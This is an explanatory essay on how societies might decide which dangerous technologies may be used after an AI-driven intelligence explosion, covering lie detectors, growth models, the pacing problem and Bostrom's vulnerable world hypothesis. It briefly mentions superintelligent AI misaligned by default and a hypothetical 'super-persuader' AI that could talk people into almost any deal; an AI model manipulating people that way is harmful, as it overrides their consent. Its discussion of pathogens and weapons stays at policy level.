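# Governing Dangerous Technologies After an Intelligence Explosion: Who Decides Which May Be Used, and How

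## What would have to be decided, and where does the question come from?

The governance of dangerous technologies after an intelligence explosion is a problem in AI policy and political theory. If AI systems took over most research and this produced many powerful inventions within a few years, someone would have to decide which ones to allow, who may use them and for what. Governments already make such decisions about explosives, medicines and pathogens, but they usually consider one technology at a time and have years to debate it. The concern is that an intelligence explosion would require many of these decisions, with little time for each.

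### From AI research to factories

An *intelligence explosion* is a sharp acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI systems doing AI research, that fits years of advances into months or less. Nobody has observed one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it could happen. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, an AI company in effect gains a larger research staff. That staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. The loop could run on software alone, because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

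The feedback loop could also stall. Ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a long training run takes months even with very capable designers. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and partly mixed. They think that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would start the loop, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

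If the loop did run for a while, it might end in *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. AI that can do the job of an AI researcher can probably, with some delay, also do the job of a chemist or a materials scientist. This could lead to a *technology explosion*, a burst of new technologies in many fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think a century's worth of progress within a decade is more likely than not. But Chan and colleagues think even AI that beats humans at everything might not speed up technology very much, because running experiments, getting unusual materials and complying with regulation all take time.

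The last link is physical production. At present, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If robots and AI could do nearly all skilled manual work, factories could make robots, and robots could build more factories, mines and power stations, with little human labour. This *industrial explosion* would also produce more chips and electricity for AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that the technology explosion is enough to produce most of the problems they discuss, so the subject does not depend on the whole chain. But the industrial part still matters, because it could greatly increase the quantity of technologies that already exist. Their example is nuclear weapons, which are eighty years old but which an economy many times larger could build in far greater numbers. A technology that people tolerate at today's quantities might need a new rule at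 a thousand times the quantity, even if nobody had invented anything.

### Finnveden's claim

The expectation that politics would then focus much more on such rules comes, in its plainest form, from one line by Lukas Finnveden. His January 2024 list of research projects on how to govern explosive growth appears in *Project Ideas* (2024) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He wrote that good worlds after an intelligence explosion would eventually look quite different from ours, including in their politics, and the first difference he named was more focus on "deciding what sorts of crazy technology can be used in what ways".

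He also lists four other changes. Politics would have less need to focus on economic growth to meet the material needs of people now alive. Digital minds (minds that run as software) might hold political rights, which would force enormous changes on institutions whose citizens have so far all been biological. Circumstances might come to favour a different form of government, and he worries that the shift would be away from democracy. Finally, people would have strong incentives to hand parts of politics, such as drafting proposals, negotiating and persuading, to AI systems that do them more effectively.

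Finnveden wrote "more focus", which is much weaker than saying that politics would be mainly about technology. He was also describing worlds that turn out well. In a world that turned out badly, these decisions might never be made. He gave no separate argument for the claim, which is one bullet point among several.

The items on the list also overlap. Finnveden asks what would happen to one person, one vote if creating a new person were as easy as copying a file. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) had already set out the options: deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let voting power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. Restricting the creation of new persons is a rule about who may use a technology and how much, so at least part of the change in citizenship would be a decision about technology.

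### What "governing a technology" can mean

Finnveden lists lie detection among the inventions that might pose big risks and might also help with other risks. That makes it a clear example of a *dual-use technology*, one that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes.

Present methods of detecting lies are poor. *What lies beneath*, an explainer from the Toulouse School of Economics, says that people generally do little better than chance at spotting lies, and that algorithms can beat chance but are far from accurate enough to settle a court case. The polygraph, which looks for bodily signs of stress, can pick up irrelevant influences even in the laboratory and does worse outside it. MIT Technology Review points out that nobody can say how well it has worked for the police, because guilty people who beat the test almost never admit it later and innocent people who fail it often give false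 confessions.

A technology explosion might produce a lie detector that is cheap and nearly always right. *A Mental Trespass?* (Sen, Haut and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical version, a phone app that judges honesty from a person's face, movements and voice. Courts, employers, police forces and treaty inspectors would have a use for it. "Governing" it could mean at least seven different decisions.

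The earliest decision is whether anyone should do the research. Deciding not to develop a technology at all is called *relinquishment*. It would be awkward here because the detector relies on software that reads faces and voices, which has many other uses, and a ban on studying that software would also stop a lot of harmless work. Relinquishment would also mean never finding out how much good the detector could have done. Sen and colleagues did not argue for relinquishment. They expected rapid progress and thought it irresponsible to put off discussing the consequences any longer.

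A government might instead allow research but restrict building the device. Laboratories could make a few prototypes to measure the error rate, and no company could release a product until they had measured it. This step matters more for lie detection than for most inventions because, as the trouble with the polygraph suggests, there may never be good evidence on the device's accuracy if police start using it before it is tested.

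Who may possess a technology is another separate question. A lie detector locked in a courthouse would affect society very differently from one on every phone. In Sen and colleagues' scenario, anyone can ask a stranger about their politics or sexual orientation and know at once whether the answer is honest. That can do harm without involving a court or employer, so rules for courts and employers would not stop it. Limiting who may own a detector might, at least until copies leaked.

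The law could also regulate use, letting people own lie detectors but forbidding them to test anyone who has not agreed. Most American courts already treat the polygraph in roughly this way, excluding the results unless both parties consent, according to MIT Technology Review. This rule works fairly well for a bad test, because people know that an innocent person has reasons to refuse. With a nearly perfect test, those reasons mostly disappear and refusing starts to look like an admission of guilt, so the same rule would protect people much less than it does now.

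A *purpose-based rule* permits or forbids something according to what it is used for. Police could use the same lie detector to ask a suspect where he was on the night of a murder, to ask a detained protester who organised the march, or to question an officer accused of brutality. Many people would want to allow the first and third uses and forbid the second. Similarly, an employer could use it to ask staff about missing stock or about sympathy for a trade union. Rules on research or manufacture cannot draw these distinctions. They are easier to enforce, because there are fewer laboratories to monitor than conversations, but they block the good uses along with the bad.

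Who uses a lie detector can matter as much as what it is used for. American federal law has barred private employers from using polygraphs on their employees, while police forces have used them for decades. The strongest case for a reliable detector is probably in treaty inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as whatever gives one party more confidence that another is keeping to the rules. It notes that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, so physical access often has to replace them. An inspector who could ask the head of a weapons laboratory whether there was a second site, and trust the answer, would need less of that access. Finnveden points out that someone who means to keep a commitment could also use lie detection to prove it, but he warns that people could prove they mean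 to carry out threats in the same way.

Leaving the choice to private individuals is also a decision about who may use a technology, and its effects may be larger than the number of users suggests. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) found that lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates. The Toulouse School of Economics explainer suggests that accusations are rare without an algorithm because an accuser who cannot tell whether someone is lying may hurt both parties, and is held accountable if the accusation is false. An algorithm that makes that judgement could remove some of the restraint. Low take-up is therefore little reassurance to people who don't want to live among constant accusations.

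The remaining decision is when each use may begin and how long permission lasts. A country could let treaty inspectors start immediately, make courts wait until error rates have been published for several years, and give the police a licence that expires unless parliament renews it. Timing matters because early uses can lead to *lock-in*, in which a regime, a rule or a set of values becomes very hard to change, possibly for good. Bostrom and colleagues observe that automated security and surveillance could help a regime survive without the support of wider elites or the public. A working loyalty test for officials would help in the same way, and a regime that had one before any rules existed would have little reason to write them.

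### Governing AI and governing what AI invents

Most work on AI governance concerns how companies train, test, secure and release AI systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to see how far AI companies have automated their research, to develop ways of steering and constraining an intelligence explosion, and to prepare society to adapt to one. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan written as a scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A country could do all of this without deciding whether employers may use lie detectors in interviews.

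Solving *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, would not settle the matter either. An obedient AI system would presumably build the detector for a tyrant as readily as for a judge, unless someone had decided that it should not. Finnveden's series at Forethought presents most of its projects as worth doing even if aligned AI were guaranteed. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, that humanity either fails at alignment and loses everything or succeeds and lets AI solve the rest.

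Still, the two subjects overlap a great deal, mainly because AI would be the source of the new technologies. Whoever controls the pace of AI research has some control over how fast new decisions arise. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion would leave less time to coordinate on slowing or forgoing particular technologies. A slower explosion would allow more time for decisions about all of them, good and bad alike. Finnveden floats a blunt norm of this kind, under which technology and the economy would never grow more than about five times as fast as in 2023.

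The decisions would also cover AI itself. Finnveden's list of technologies that could pose big risks includes superintelligent AI that is misaligned by default, as well as bioweapons. Many of the other inventions, including the lie detector, would also be AI systems. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost any unaided person into almost any deal. They argue that if one existed, a person's consent could no longer make a transaction acceptable as it usually does, and that perhaps consent should count only when the person had a qualified AI adviser of their own.

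That suggestion already treats AI as a tool for governing. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas appear in much of this literature, discussed this possibility at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast. He said that trustworthy superhuman advisers could change how governments work, and that a society could also use AI to lock in its values. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some hard decisions can wait for such advisers but others cannot, because certain problems would arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and certain solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only beforehand. The advisers may also lack independence, since a regulator who asks an AI system whether to permit a new invention may be consulting a product of the company that wants to sell the invention.

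### Who has worked on the question

Few people have worked on this question directly. In the first version of their paper, written in 2016, Bostrom and colleagues worried that superintelligence might discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once invented, and that stopping it could take extreme and novel kinds of global agreement, surveillance and restraint. They asked in which direction policy should move, whatever one's politics, and left concrete options to later work. Bostrom developed the idea separately as the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which holds that at some level of technology civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless policing and global governance become much stronger. In 2024, Finnveden wrote that exploring solutions to this problem "hasn't really been done in depth". His article lists projects for other people to take up, and he calls it very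 incomplete.

The writers also know each other. In his introduction to the series (Forethought, 2024), Finnveden says that few of the ideas are original to him, and he thanks Shulman, Moorhouse and Daniel Kokotajlo, among others, for comments. Moorhouse later wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* with MacAskill, and Kokotajlo is a co-author of *AI 2040*. Bostrom and his co-authors also thank Shulman. Agreement among these works therefore comes partly from shared conversations, and it should count for less than the same agreement among strangers.

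Chan and colleagues are a wider group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, but they mostly make proposals about AI research and offer little on what people may do with its results. Anyone drafting a law on lie detectors would have to work from the older literature on polygraphs, arms inspections and weapons bans, most of which deals with technologies that arrived one at a time.

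## How fast would new technologies arrive, and could today's institutions keep up?

Whether governments could keep up after an intelligence explosion depends on how fast research would go and how long governments take to decide. Past decision times are well documented, but the speed of future research is much more speculative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates a century of progress in a decade, which is a good starting point because the calculation is public and simple enough to check.

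### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is the amount of research effort and α is a constant. Economists usually measure A by *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. MacAskill and Moorhouse take its normal growth to be 1.25% a year, with the number of researchers growing by 4% a year. "A century of progress" here therefore means that productivity grows to about 3.5 times its starting level, as it would after a hundred years at 1.25% a year.

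The two exponents represent two reasons why research gets less productive. λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work when they work at the same time. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times faster. β accounts for people finding the easy ideas first. With β at 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to about a fifth unless research effort rises. Both values come from a study of the period from 1930 to 2015 by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, but the value of λ is an assumption because it is hard to measure separately from β.

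To make technology grow ten times faster straight away, research effort has to rise about 21.5 times, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is ten. But the difficulty of finding new ideas then also rises ten times faster, so maintaining that pace requires research effort to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, that multiplies research effort by about another 29, for a total increase of a bit over 600 times. If research effort climbs smoothly instead of jumping on the first day, it has to end up higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it would have to double about once a year, which is roughly a thousandfold increase over the decade.

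Human research effort, growing at 4% a year, would take about 160 years to increase 600-fold. AI could get there much sooner. The computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times, so the number of equivalent AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. The conservative projection assumes no further growth in the computing power used for training and no feedback loop in software. In that projection, research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches the research effort of humanity, which is a ten-million-fold rise over ten years. (One later passage in the paper gives ten billion, but the calculation uses ten million.) According to the equation, technology would then advance about 50-fold, equivalent to more than three hundred years of progress at the normal rate.

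### Experiments and equipment

So far the equation treats research as if it were only thinking. Chemists also need laboratories, and drug developers have to wait and see what happens to patients. To correct for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into cognitive work, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

They take the 0.7 from labour's share of American research spending. If P does not grow at all, the initial jump in cognitive work has to be nearly four times larger than before, and the growth after that about 43% faster. They round this extra requirement up to tenfold, which brings the total to 10,000-fold. The conservative projection is still a thousand times larger than that.

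However, this result depends heavily on the form of the equation. When C and P multiply like this, enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse give some reasons to believe this. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments, use simulations in some fields, and get more out of existing data. But they also consider a more pessimistic assumption, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. This could happen if researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. In that case, ten million times more research effort gives growth of 19.6% a year, about thirteen times a normal rate of 1.5%. That calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding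 ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case is no longer clear once this is included.

The predicted century's worth of technological progress could still arrive even if the estimated amount of AI research is off by a factor of a thousand. But it might not arrive at all if the forecast is wrong about how well thinking substitutes for experiments. I don't know of any data that could settle this, since nobody has ever increased research effort a millionfold.

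The century of progress is also an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that enough advances in mathematics and computer science could produce it even if medicine made no progress. Regulators would then see many new theorems and a lot of new software, but hardly any new drugs to review.

### Whether AI research would speed itself up

The conservative projection doesn't include a feedback loop in software. Such a loop could make everything happen sooner, and Chan and colleagues examine how likely that is. They use nearly the same equation, but A is now the quality of AI software, and research effort rises in proportion to A because AI systems do all the research.

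If the software doubles in quality, the workforce doubles too. This multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. The *returns to research effort*, r, is λ divided by β. As long as r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. When r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and when r is below 1, it gradually slows.

Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of these estimates, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, AI progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

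These estimates are very uncertain, though. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval includes values below 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r look too low.

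These figures are for AI software only. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values give a ratio of 0.75 divided by 2.4, or about 0.3. Technology in general would not speed itself up in this way. To speed up, it would need a growing supply of AI research effort.

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions, and r measures only the first, diminishing returns. The second is the supply of computing power and data. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, an explosion driven by software alone is probably impossible, but nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments need this. Internet text is on course to run short after 2028 even at the present rate of progress. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder in biology.

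The third friction is that some tasks resist automation. Theoretical work suggests that automating everything else fast enough could overcome this, but there is little evidence about which tasks those would be. The fourth is the time needed for long training runs, which now take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid these runs by improving a finished model instead, but it is unclear how far that can go.

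### Has the acceleration begun?

The r estimates describe a world where AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the feedback loop as it works now, while people still do some of the research. They measure the general ability of AI models with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They find that AI progress would keep accelerating, without any extra people or chips, if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

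On their figures, doubling research effort roughly doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% a point. Their rough estimate of the gain since companies began using AI agents to write code is 9% a point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by about half, and each round of improvement is weaker than the last.

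However, the 9% figure has been rising, and it is based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Assessments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also show no break from the trend so far. In July 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In September it said that the effect of its newer Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models on its internal research was in line with current trends, and METR's outside testing was consistent with this. Anthropic is partly evaluating its own work, but the agreement with METR and with Cunningham and colleagues makes its conclusion more believable.

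Progress "in line with current trends" can still be fast, because the trend has already steepened once. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it looks more like the result of a new method than of AI improving itself.

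AI progress may have sped up a second time in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, reports that the model scored about eight points above one released two months earlier, a gain that used to take around six months. The size of the speedup depends on which model is taken as the start of the new trend. The new trend is 1.86 times steeper than the old one if it starts at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times steeper if it starts at Opus 4.6. One unusually good model is also not enough evidence that a faster pace will last.

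Anthropic reports that AI now writes over 80% of its approved code, and Chan and colleagues cite its figures showing that the share of research work AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year. It is still puzzling that progress hasn't sped up more. One explanation is that coding was never the main constraint. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, which staff had put at roughly fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, guessing that making staff work about five times faster would be enough. If that is right, either the fourfold figure is exaggerated or the company is much closer to an acceleration than it thinks.

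Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical and argues that friction increases as companies add computing power and agents, so progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential. Some of that friction shows up in ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

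A self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun by the autumn of 2026. That is weak evidence about the next few years, because the effect that would have to grow for one to begin is growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to design its own successor is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to a different step in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they accept that AI methods may improve quickly but expect the effects on society to take decades. An invention has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to restructure around it. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and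 Kapoor also expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since developers there have to learn from careful use in the real world.

The economic record so far supports their view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as tuning algorithms, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. AI progress could accelerate in the narrow capabilities while the broad ones stay largely unchanged.

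One reply is that the rewards for moving quickly would be much larger than with electric motors. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country that waived permits and built as fast as it could would soon have most of the world's industry, so only a few countries would need to do so. This seems plausible for factories that robots can build and run. It is less convincing for hospitals and schools, where the slow part is getting people to change what they do.

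A more serious problem is that some harms need very little diffusion. A new pathogen could kill many people without any company adopting it, and a secret police force could use a reliable lie detector while employers were still deciding whether to buy one. Slow diffusion gives society time to adjust to technologies whose effects depend on widespread use, but it gives much less protection against a technology that is dangerous in the hands of one government or small group.

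Regulation also slows diffusion. A new drug spreads slowly partly because nobody may sell it before a regulator approves it, whereas new software usually faces no such barrier. Regulators can therefore count on this delay only where the law already requires review before a technology is used. Elsewhere, it would be circular to argue that they will have plenty of time because regulation slows diffusion.

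### How long decisions take

The successful effort to ban chemical weapons took seventeen years. Governments set up a working group at the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980, signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and brought it into force in 1997. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, describes a failure, the United Nations talks on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. After eight years, governments had found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion for the following year.

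National regulators are faster. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review, although the trials beforehand usually take years. It can move faster in an emergency, but some steps still have a minimum length. In 2020, a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the FDA to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

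If technology moved at ten times its present pace, a process of ten years would span a century of technology at the old pace. The same multiplication gives the following:

| Process | Length | Technology that would arrive meanwhile, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from working group to entry into force | 17 years | 170 years |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, up to the end of 2021 | 8 years | 80 years |
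| Standard FDA review of a new drug | 10 months | more than 8 years |
| Minimum notice for an FDA advisory meeting | 15 days | 5 months |

This mismatch between the speed of technology and the speed of law is called the *pacing problem*. It already exists, and Trager thinks present technologies urgently need new rules even if discovery never speeds up. If discovery were ten times faster, a treaty could be obsolete before it came into force, because nobody would still want to build the weapons it defined.

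The table slightly overstates the problem, since officials could shorten some of these periods. AI systems might read a drug application in minutes, and a legislature could reduce the notice for a meeting to two days. But a good part of the delay has nothing to do with reading or drafting. The talks on autonomous weapons, for example, did not fail for lack of time. Trager explains that chemical and biological weapons were easier to ban because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons available, whereas autonomous weapons look likely to become more useful. Trager also expects that some states would probably refuse the intrusive inspections that a ban would need.

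Other delays serve a purpose. The notice period gives outsiders a chance to object, and a long trial can reveal side effects that a short one would miss. A regulator that dropped these steps to decide cases ten times faster would keep up with its caseload but make more mistakes.

Even able, well-informed people can also make worse decisions when they have to decide quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running at ten times its actual speed. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, they would have chosen quite differently and taken far more risks.

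### Why protection may arrive late

Faster technological change causes trouble when people and institutions don't speed up with it. If invention, debate and lawmaking all happened ten times faster, nobody would fall behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven speedup to a century with the usual amount of new technology in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Fields of research would also speed up by different amounts. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology can advance through reasoning and simulation, but particle physics needs expensive machines, and drug development needs patients and time. A regulator might therefore see no change in one area and be overwhelmed in another.

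This becomes dangerous when a threat comes from a field that moves faster than the one producing the protection against it. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each person.

If research accelerates but the delivery of defenses does not, more threats can emerge before each defense arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that designing a dangerous virus takes five years, as does designing a vaccine against it, and that producing and delivering the vaccine takes two more. If design becomes ten times faster, each design takes six months. Producing and delivering the vaccine still takes two years, during which someone could now design four more viruses.

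Computer security may be more balanced, because attackers and defenders both work mostly in software and AI could help both at similar speed. But attackers can skip the meetings and approvals that an organisation may need before it installs a patch. The order in which AI abilities arrive also matters. If models that can help design pathogens come before good safeguards against misuse, defenders start late, however fast they work afterwards.

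Chan and colleagues conclude that many preparations have to start before the capabilities exist, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Some of this preparation is straightforward, since a country can build spare vaccine factories without knowing which virus it will face. Writing rules for an invention that nobody has yet described is much harder.

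## Which technologies would need a decision, and what makes them dangerous?

Nobody can list in advance what a technology explosion would invent, but we can describe what would make an invention dangerous enough to need a rule. The best-known attempt is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. If it ever does, it won't be able to put the ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

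His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make, but physicists in 1933 had no way of knowing that. Suppose a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too, and he could not have warned them properly without revealing it. Governments could hardly have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world.

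Bostrom's exact version of the vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
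- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than twice the combined death toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

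Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation might survive, because the world could leave the default condition or somebody could invent a protection in time.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The easy bomb is an example of *easy mass destruction*, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably use it to devastate civilisation. A technology that does more damage per attack can be harder to use and still pose this danger. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

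In a *safe first strike*, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines that the other side could not reliably find, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped with little damage, and fear of the other side's attack could have been enough to start a war, even if neither government had unusual motives.

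Bostrom's third kind consists of *many small harms* that add up, as in a much worse version of global warming. He imagines an action that saves each person a small part of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. A saving of less than 1% of income might be enough to tempt half the world.

The last kind is a *hidden catastrophic risk*. In 1954, American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield six megatons and at most eight. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, Manhattan Project scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right. Bostrom reserves this category for bad luck, where even people who cooperated well would have gone ahead because they thought the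 benefits outweighed the risks. If they went ahead only because they feared a rival, he would put the disaster in the same category as the first strike.

### Counting the people who might misuse a technology

For easy mass destruction, a simple multiplication gives a rough idea of the danger:

expected successful attacks = people with access × share willing to misuse it × chance of success

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The table uses one in a million and, for illustration, a one-in-ten chance that an attempt succeeds.

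| People with access | People willing to misuse it | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 specialists | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 million trained people | 10 | 1 |
| Everyone (8.2 billion) | 8,200 | 820 |

If each attack destroyed a city, 820 of them would devastate civilisation, while a single one would be terrible but survivable. But if one attack could kill billions, even the middle row would be intolerable, because an expected value of one means about a 63% chance that at least one attack succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

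Nobody has measured the share of people who would do this, and it probably differs between rows. Laboratories can screen the specialists they hire, but people who want to cause harm may also seek out the training. A technology explosion would probably increase access most of all. Finnveden's list for Forethought suggests a rule of thumb that rapid technological growth makes products more effective and cheaper to produce, and this applies to weapons too. AI assistance could also raise the chance of success.

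### Where the expected technologies fit

Engineered pathogens are the clearest example of easy mass destruction. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that synthetic pathogens could be even more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to reduce the expertise and resources needed to make them, which would move the world toward the lower rows of the table.

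They also discuss armed drones the size of a large beetle, and calculate that one for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They allow 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres for each drone, but mistakenly put this at 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. At the correct volume, their ten billion drones would need 320,000 cubic metres, while the hangar in their example holds about 260,000. However, 8.2 billion drones, one for each person now alive, would fill it almost exactly, so the claim roughly holds. It suggests that someone could build such an arsenal quickly and secretly, but it doesn't show that the drones could find their targets or get past any defences. The drones would mainly raise the danger of a first strike if only governments could afford them, but would give small groups an easy means of mass destruction if they could afford them too.

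The danger from nuclear weapons also depends on how cheap they become. Finnveden lists cheap nuclear weapons, which small groups might acquire, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about the vastly larger arsenals that states could build in an industrial explosion. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a full nuclear exchange with today's arsenals would probably not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but an exchange with arsenals orders of magnitude larger would be much more likely to cause one.

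Effective missile defence could be dangerous even though it is protective. A country that had it could launch a nuclear first strike without fearing retaliation. A leading power that expected its rivals to build it might attack them before they finished building it.

*Atomically precise manufacturing* would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place, somewhat like a 3D printer that works at the scale of atoms. Some versions must be possible, since living cells already assemble proteins in a similar way. Many of the products would be useful, such as computer chips, targeted medicines and devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air. But the same machines might make the weapons described above, or mirror bacteria, against which natural immune systems have little defence. The technology is hard to place under any one of Bostrom's headings because the danger depends on what people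 make with it.

Nuclear fusion plants could together do harm even if each contributed only a little. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's extreme example, fusion plants produce half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, and the planet warms by about 25°C. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it radiates. Seen from space, Earth has an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin (−18°C). Adding half as much heat as Earth now absorbs from the Sun would multiply that temperature by the fourth root of 1.5, or about 1.107. This is a rise of about 27°C. If "half" also counts the sunlight that Earth reflects, the rise is about 37°C.

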